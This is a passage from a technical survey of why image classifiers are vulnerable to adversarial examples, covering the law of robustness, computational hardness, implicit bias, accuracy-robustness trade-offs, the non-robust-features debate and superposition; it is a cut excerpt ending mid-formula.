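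Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extends the law to other data distributions. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel out. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't jump by more than $2L$ at a kink, so the network can always be rewritten with moderate weights. This result doesn't extend to three layers, where Bubeck and Sellke found networks with enormous weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, the question is still partly open.

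### More computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a problem in which a robust classifier exists and a few examples are enough to identify it, but finding it appears to take exponential time. They choose a few hidden directions at random in a $d$-dimensional space. In all other directions, both classes follow the same bell curve. Along each hidden direction, the points of each class cluster around a series of narrow spikes, and the spikes of one class fall in the gaps between those of the other. The heights and positions of the spikes are chosen so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of a bell curve.

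Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, because the small gaps along many directions add up to a large distance. To anyone else, the two classes look the same. The last step is to add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. An ordinary learner needs only that coordinate to tell the classes apart. But an attacker with a budget larger than $\rho$ can erase this difference, and the learner then has to find the hidden directions.

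The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data and include gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, even if every average is extremely precise, although about $d$ examples contain enough information to identify one. In this version, the robust classifier withstands only changes much smaller than the inputs. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem where the robust classifier withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs, and shows that finding it is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

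Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier for which adversarial examples exist but are hard to find.

These results prove that robustness can be much harder to compute than accuracy, but only for artificial problems. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn named natural data as the most important open question. Photographs may be different. In their artificial problem, an efficient learner can hardly beat chance under even a slight attack, whereas on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ordinary gradient descent does far better than chance under the standard attack. If computation is the obstacle for photographs, it can explain only the part of the gap between accuracy and robustness that remains after adversarial training.

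### A different training method

A network can have enough data and parameters and still end up non-robust because of the solution gradient descent finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir illustrated this with $d$ orthogonal training points. Point $i$ has $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half of the points are labeled $+1$ and the rest $-1$.

One two-layer ReLU network that fits these points has a separate neuron for each. Neuron $j$ has weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. Its input is $2-1=1$ at its own point and $0-1=-1$ at every other point, where the ReLU outputs zero. The network adds the outputs of the neurons for positive points and subtracts those for negative points, so it gives the right label at every one of these points. Changing a point by less than $\sqrt d/2$ can't activate another neuron or switch off the active one, so it can't flip the answer.

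Now halve the weights to $x_j/d$ and remove the bias. Each neuron still outputs 1 at its own point, and it receives exactly 0 at all the others, so the training outputs don't change. But every neuron is now on the verge of becoming active. Starting from a positive point, an attacker adds $4/\sqrt d$ to each of the $d/2$ coordinates that belong to negative points. Each negative neuron then outputs only $4/d$, but together they subtract 2, and the answer goes from $+1$ to $-1$. The length of this change is

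$$\frac{4}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac d2}=2\sqrt2,$$

however large $d$ is.

All the neurons of a class can also be merged into one, with the sum of their weights. The resulting two-neuron network still fits every point exactly. The table compares the three networks for $d=3{,}072$. Scaling one layer up and the other down can change the sum of squared weights and biases without changing the output, so the last column gives the smallest sum that produces the same function.

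| Network | Distance from a training point to the boundary | Sum of squared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with bias | 27.7 | about 6,150 |
| One neuron per point, no bias | 1.4 | 111 |
| One neuron per class, no bias | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The most robust network has by far the largest parameters, mainly because of the biases that keep its neurons inactive. This matters because of a known property of gradient descent on such networks. Once every training point is on the correct side, further training with the usual losses moves the parameters towards a solution of

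$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Training may stop at a stationary point, where no small adjustment helps, instead of reaching the true minimum, so the table is only an illustration. Vardi and Yehudai's theorem covers every stationary point. If the $m$ training points are nearly at right angles to each other and both classes are well represented, one perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the network's answer on all of them, whatever the network's width.

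That theorem requires fewer training points than dimensions and does not cover new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for data that fall into $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and lie at nearly right angles to each other, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands any change up to $\sqrt d/8$ on almost every new input. Gradient descent leads to networks that are just as accurate on new inputs, but a change of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ can flip their predictions.

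A linear classifier shows where the $\sqrt k$ comes from. Let its weights be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by $d$. Its score at each centre is $\pm1$, and its slope has length $\sqrt{k/d}$ because all $k$ centres contribute to it, so the boundary is $\sqrt{d/k}$ away. The robust network, by contrast, responds to only one centre at a time. The trained networks aren't linear, but Frei and colleagues proved that they are also sensitive to all $k$ centres at once. The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on nearly every input and on every network that training can reach. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which random weights could not explain. The result also holds for networks of any width, so having as many parameters as the size law requires does not guarantee robustness.

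In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed the training process and proved that, from small initial weights, every positive neuron comes to point along the average of the positive centres, and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. If each example is labelled with its cluster and not just its class, the same kind of training makes each neuron point along a single centre, and the network is robust to changes of order $\sqrt d$. The proofs require $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, a condition that no image dataset comes close to meeting for more than a handful of clusters.

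They then tested finer labels on real images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one network on the two groups and another on the original ten classes. When both networks had to choose between the two groups, the one trained on ten classes kept more of its accuracy under PGD. The same happened on MNIST when the two groups were odd and even digits. Finer labels therefore help, but not enough, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and still lose all their accuracy at the standard budget.

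It is unknown how far this bias extends beyond two-layer networks and clustered data. It does not seem to be universal even for clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other, because *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient training can learn robust classifiers for such data. The outcome must therefore depend on the details of the set-up.

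### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues argued that this may be unavoidable, and gave an example in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In the example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the first feature of each input equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta=3/\sqrt d$. Any one of these features is almost pure noise, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

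An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ moves the centre of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they point to the wrong class. For $d=10{,}000$ that is a change of 0.06 against noise of size 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Any classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

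$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta,$$

so 99% clean accuracy means at most 19% under attack.

The factor of 19 arises because an attacked input whose first feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. Those clean inputs are 19 times rarer than the attacked ones. A very accurate classifier must still get most of them right by relying on the weak features, so it gets the attacked inputs wrong. More data can't help, since the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

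Experiments on real images partly fit this picture. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the full datasets were used. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in simple models more data can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers, although in some cases the difference eventually narrows again. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On the curve fitted to the best of them, the $L_\infty$ change needed to fool a network falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

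Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the trade-off isn't inherent in standard image datasets. The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap, so Yang and colleagues measured whether classes in real datasets do too. They found the $L_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes. The distance for SVHN leaves out three faulty images.

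| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair from different classes | Half that distance, divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

If two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than $r$. Such a change leaves the input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the other. By this measure, the usual budgets are well within the range that allows a classifier to be both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the trade-off, because robust networks did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that gap and improved both clean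 and robust accuracy.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a finite sample in a high-dimensional space is nearly always well separated. Suppose we drew 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features. Even the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, because at least one of the 10,000 noisy features would differ by that much. That is over thirty times the separation the test requires for a budget of 0.06, yet no classifier for this distribution is both robust and very accurate. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every member of each class, including images nobody has taken yet.

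People easily recognise images after changes of this size, which is better evidence that the trade-off isn't inherent in the images. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from such patterns, and would lose it when robust training stops them from using the patterns.

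## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues invented the fragile patterns in their example. Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras, looked for such patterns in real photographs and concluded that they are common. In their view, a network fooled by an adversarial example is working as it was trained to. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses anything that predicts the label. It treats a tail or a pair of ears the same way as an equally predictive pattern that no person can see. An attacker who reverses enough of the invisible patterns changes the network's answer without changing the tail or the ears.

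### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change to each image,

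$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x$. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds. Its first feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With 10,000 weak features, the attacker may change each input by up to 0.06, which lowers the first feature's usefulness only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, once rescaled, is a better predictor, with a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack lowers this to −0.95.

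In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training raises the weight of any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the feature is robust. Adversarial training distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones because its loss depends on how well each feature correlates with the label after the attack.

### A dataset without the fragile patterns

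If the fragile patterns are in the data, removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network choose. Its penultimate layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the network bases its answer on these numbers alone. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its list was as close as possible to that of $x$:

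$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The researchers gave the result $x_r$ the label of $x$. Whatever the robust network responds to in $x_r$ should then match the label, while the rest of the picture comes from the randomly chosen starting image, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's penultimate layer. They then trained new networks on each dataset, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images with $L_2$ perturbation budgets.

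| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The important result is in the third row, where ordinary training gave a network a fair amount of resistance when only the images had changed, although it normally gives almost none. This also happened when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to shape the images, so the images were not just encoding one network's weights. It is therefore hard to attribute the vulnerability entirely to some component of the training procedure, because these networks were trained with every component and were still partly robust.

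A network trained on the altered images is much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the altered images differ from normal ones. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, it correctly classified 77% of its training images, 62% of new images altered in the same way, and 48% of normal test images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack instead of PGD. They measured 18.9% at the $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and 12.4% in one $L_\infty$ test with half the usual budget. They say the original result gives a false sense of robustness. That seems too strong for the $L_2$ case, where their figure is only three points below the original, but the effect is clearly small.

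### A dataset with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment trains a new network on mislabelled adversarial images. It works the other way round, keeping only the fragile patterns. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 push each training image towards a target class $t$, which then becomes its label. A picture of a cat might therefore be labelled "ship". If the perturbations were meaningless, training on them would not help the new network recognise real ships.

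Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the first, $t$ is random, so the visible content of an image barely predicts its label. In the second, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so every altered cat is labeled "deer" and every altered deer is labeled "dog". The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relies on it will classify a real cat as a deer. To classify real images correctly, the network has to rely on what it learned from the perturbations.

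| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second version is more convincing because learning the visible patterns there would make the network misclassify clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the new network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class in the list 16.2% of the time. When an adversarially trained network guided the perturbations instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Such a network doesn't respond to fragile patterns, so its perturbations didn't contain them, and the new network learned the visible patterns with their shifted labels. The 43.7% accuracy also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the figure was 44%.

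This is strong evidence against overfitting as the general cause, because a quirk that helps one network memorise its training images wouldn't help a different network recognise new ones.

The size of the effect varies, however. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) replicated the second version with ordinary PGD. With an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, the new network gave the true class for 33.2% of clean images and the next class for 27.3%. With the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The network still learned something about the true classes from the perturbations, but it learned more from the visible patterns. So the experiment shows that a network can use fragile patterns when visible ones compete with them, but not that it generally prefers them.

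Nakkiran also noticed that an attacker could ruin a classifier by making invisible changes to correctly labelled training data. If the attacker perturbs every training image slightly towards the next class without changing the labels, a network trained on these images will, by the same logic, tend to call cats birds and dogs deer.

### What adversarial training gives up

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case that can be solved exactly. Two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance within a class. A coordinate whose average differs little between the classes can still get a large weight if it varies very little within each class.

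In a simple example, a linear classifier separates two classes using two coordinates. In one class, the first coordinate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other class has the same standard deviations, but its means are -1 and -0.1. With weights of 1 and 40, the classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% using the first coordinate alone, but its boundary is only 0.125 from the centre of each class.

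For a slightly simplified attacker with an $L_2$ budget, they proved that adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces each variance with

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma_i^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The formula makes the classifier behave as if the consistent coordinate were much noisier than it is. For $1/\lambda=0.1$, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, and the boundary moves out to 0.77 from each centre. Accuracy falls to 86%.

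Adversarial training also turns the gradient towards the line that joins the two class centres, reducing the angle between them from 83° to 40°. The paper uses this to explain why a robust network's gradients look more like the objects in the picture.

The ordinary boundary in this example is as tilted as the ones Tanay and Griffin described, but for a different reason. Their boundaries lean into a direction that carries no information, while this one leans into a direction that carries a lot, which a training method has to discard to straighten the boundary. The analysis also fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness takes more data, since a learner that is not allowed to use the consistent coordinate has less to learn from in each example.

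Robustness doesn't always require giving up accuracy. In another two-dimensional example from Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training finds a fragile boundary even though a robust and perfectly accurate one exists.

### The debate in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online machine-learning journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described two possible worlds. In World 1, attacks exploit directions that are irrelevant to classifying natural images, and better training might remove the weakness. In World 2, attacks exploit directions that help to classify natural images. The researchers argued that in World 1 a network trained on relabelled images could not have succeeded on clean photographs, because the features it learned would not have helped to classify them.

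They also accept that some adversarial examples come from flaws in a particular model, and they don't think the dataset is the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn the fragile features at all. Their thesis is therefore that fixing the flaws in models won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests.

**Leaking robust features.** One objection was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible patterns. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" have values of 1.1 (the real cats) and −0.9 (the dogs), which average 0.1, while those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn from this difference that higher values mean "cat", and would then classify every clean image correctly without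 using any fragile feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the size of this leak. He took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only those features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on clean test images, whereas the CIFAR-10 network had scored 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so the leak accounts for about a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. That is a lower bound, because non-linear robust features might leak more. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but 88% is the original result for Restricted ImageNet.

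Goh's model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, when the target was the next class. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the second version partly to guard against leaks. It does, so the 43.7% is a better measure of how much a model can learn from non-robust features than the more often quoted 63.3%.

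In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a CIFAR-10 network for only two passes through the data, after which it classified about 63% of test images correctly. He then had it label the training set and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

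In a stranger version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network was trained only on the clothing with these labels, and it classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Even wrong labels contain some information about how the first network classifies images.

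Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description and said it restated their own hypothesis. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, a second network can learn that green suggests "frog", which helps it recognize real frogs. The second network has learned a feature from the first, and it can do well on clean images only if that feature is useful. This seems a good answer. Wallace's experiments do show that success on mislabelled data isn't by itself a sign of fragile features, since the second network may have learned from something plainly visible, like a green background. But when the target is random or the next class, the label doesn't come from the first network's natural mistakes, so anything true that the second network learns about the target class must come from the perturbation.

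Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous" because every data distribution has such features. From any robust feature, we can build a second function that agrees with it on natural images but has the opposite value at points right beside them. The second function is just as useful and not at all robust, but we learn nothing about the data from it.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related problem with linear features $f(x)=a\cdot x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$. Under an $L_2$ attack, their usefulness is

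$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The second term is large when $a$ points in a direction in which the images hardly vary. Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in pictures of trucks and frogs, and none of these directions was both useful and fragile. He could make a useful, fragile feature by adding many weak, fragile ones, as Tsipras and colleagues had done. But he could also make one by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. The mixture fits the definition, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

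In their published reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues didn't address the definition. They said that the thesis needs only some attacks to exploit useful features, and Nakkiran accepts that some do. In their reply to Goh, they agreed that the definition allows such mixtures and that a more precise one is needed, but added that the experiment is stricter than the definition. If the network's fragile features were Goh's mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part. A new network trained on the next-class version would then learn to link the useful part with the wrong class and have low accuracy on clean images, which is not what happened. Nakkiran's artificial functions would fail the same test, because the new network has to learn a pattern that also predicts labels in clean photographs.

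The last objection was that research on small adversarial perturbations covers only part of a larger problem, distribution shift, in which models fail on data that differ from their training data. Researchers who study distribution shift had long held that networks rely on superficial patterns, some of which are easy to demonstrate without an attacker. One network was trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. It still classified half of them correctly, although the filtered pictures look plain grey to a person. Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling other kinds of change. In one test, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

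Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what a model should withstand, and welcomed the grey pictures as further evidence that networks use patterns people can't see. They disagreed only about the history, writing that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose, rather than as a result of learning useful features.

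### Parts of visible patterns

This view does not specify what the fragile patterns are. They could be artefacts of the dataset, such as traces left by a type of camera, or small parts of things that people do see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argued that many are small parts of visible things. For example, a network might respond to a scrap of texture from a dog's nose, which people would not recognise on its own and an attacker can imitate with a tiny change.

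To test this, they combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on relabelled images so that the networks would rely on fragile patterns. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust patterns should be informative. If the fragile patterns were separate artefacts, networks trained with random targets should do no better than guessing on the rebuilt images, and those trained with permuted labels should do worse than guessing.

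On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% on the rebuilt images, about twice what guessing would give. The permuted-label network scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the permuted-label network scored 22% to 24%.

The ImageNet result is good evidence for entanglement. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker, since leaking robust features can explain the first figure and the second is barely above chance. Some fragile patterns may also have survived in the rebuilt images, because the robust network that shaped them was not perfectly robust. Their permuted-label network scored only 21.9% on normal CIFAR-10 test images, half the original 43.7%, which also suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

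### Usefulness outside classification

Li and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns are useful beyond supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled examples. They built datasets from a robust and an ordinary classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them with three methods that need no labels. One method trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, one to fill in missing patches, and one to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images.

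On CIFAR-10, the images with robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy under every method, while those with non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest figures were 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not "real" features of the images.

These results are consistent with the original claim, which was only about classification. A feature can predict the label well and still be of little help in filling in a missing patch. But the results do count against the stronger claim that the fragile patterns are as much a part of the data as ears and tails, so that any learner would find them. The training objective evidently affects which fragile patterns a network learns. The robust dataset wasn't a general remedy either, since a network trained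 on it by comparing altered copies of images had a robust accuracy of only 0.23%.

### Why perturbations can teach a network

The first mathematical account of the relabelling result came from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images $x_n$ that are nearly at right angles to each other. Such a network is known to end up with a linear boundary, and decides by the sign of

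$$f(z)=\sum_n\lambda_n y_n\,(x_n\cdot z),$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive numbers of similar size. The best perturbation towards the positive class therefore points along $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$, which is a weighted sum of all the positive training images minus a weighted sum of all the negative ones. It may look like noise, but it contains a trace of the whole training set.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images with target labels $t_n$. If its own weighting is $\lambda'_n$, it decides by the sign of

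$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\|}.$$

The first term comes from the mislabelled images and the second from the perturbations. The second term is the first network's decision function multiplied by a positive number. With random targets, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test image that resembles all $N$ training images slightly, the first term is at most of order $d/N$ and the second is of order $d/\sqrt N$. With enough training images, the second term is therefore larger, and the second network classifies the test image as the first does. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images, because the second network has learned the wrong labels of those training images.

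The same argument works if the perturbations are added to random noise, so a network can learn to classify natural images without having seen any. Using noise also removes the worry that mislabelled photographs in the original experiment might have had objects of the target class in the background.

The training images in CIFAR-10 cannot all be at the required right angles to each other, because there are 50,000 of them and only 3,072 dimensions. A second paper by the same three researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops this condition and proves similar results for any data distribution. It instead requires the network to be so wide that training barely changes its weights. The width must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of input dimensions, and that square is over nine million for CIFAR-10. But in the paper's experiments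 with artificial data, about 100 units were enough.

Both proofs explain how a perturbation can carry information about classes, but neither shows that the information is fragile. Kumano and colleagues say they leave this question aside. A difference between two class averages could be a visible pattern made faint by the small perturbation budget, which is the leak Goh measured.

### How widely researchers accept the view

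Li and colleagues described the view as "widely accepted" in 2023, and Kumano and colleagues called it "prevailing" in 2024. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, treats it as settled and attributes the vulnerability primarily to over-reliance on non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the view beyond everyday photographs. It also adapts the definition to tasks with several classes, so that a feature counts as non-robust if a tiny perturbation makes it indicate a different class.

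*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. This is compatible with the original definition, since a useful feature only has to be right on average. But it means that relying on fragile patterns can cause errors even when no one is attacking the network.

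Not everyone accepts the theory. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained model rather than a pattern in the data. Gorton and Lewis accept that the relabelling experiment works but attribute its success to how networks store features.

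## The view that networks store more features than they have dimensions

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause of adversarial examples in how the network stores features, rather than in the photographs. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of things that an image could contain. It can do this by letting their representations overlap, and an attacker can then use the overlaps to make the network respond to something that isn't in the picture. The proposal goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things and came across a link to adversarial examples.

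### Features as directions

The outputs of a layer's $m$ units form a list of $m$ numbers, which is a point in $m$-dimensional space. The view assumes that each feature the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in this space, given by a vector $w_i$ of length 1. If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$, the layer's output is

$$h=\sum_i x_i w_i .$$

A later layer can read the strength of feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$:

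$$w_i\cdot h=x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted activation of one feature by others. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but $m$ dimensions have room for only $m$ such directions. Superposition means storing more than $m$ features in those $m$ dimensions.

The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. The dot product of any two directions is then $-1/2$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the features perfectly. If the first two features are both present, the readings are $1/2$, $1/2$ and $-1$, and the network underestimates both by half. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold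 three features if the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn on their own to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored two of them at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

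### How small overlaps add up

High-dimensional layers can store many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores 10,000 features. Two random directions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, and about half of the overlaps are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel when added. A photograph in which nine other features are fully present then produces interference of about $0.05\times\sqrt9=0.15$ in the reading of a tenth. If the network ignores every reading below 0.5, it will rarely detect a feature that is absent.

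An attacker can instead pick the 5,000 features that overlap positively with the target and raise each of them by 0.004. Each adds only 0.0002 to the target's reading, but together they add 1, as much as if the target were fully present. Raising 5,000 randomly chosen features by the same amount would typically shift the reading by about 0.014. Natural images contain few features at a time, and which ones they contain doesn't depend on the signs of the overlaps, so they almost never have this effect. The example also suggests why perturbations look like noise, since they would consist of faint traces of thousands of things unrelated to the target.

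The arithmetic is the same as for the linear score, with features in place of pixels, and the attacker's advantage again depends on the norm. If $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squares of one direction's overlaps with all $n$ directions, including itself, add up to $n/m$. An attack of a given $L_2$ length can therefore shift a reading $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far as it could without superposition. This factor is 1.2 for the three features in a plane and five for the 10,000 features. The advantage is far larger if the limit applies to each feature separately.

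### Toy networks

In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the network receives the features themselves as input and tries to reproduce them as

$$x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

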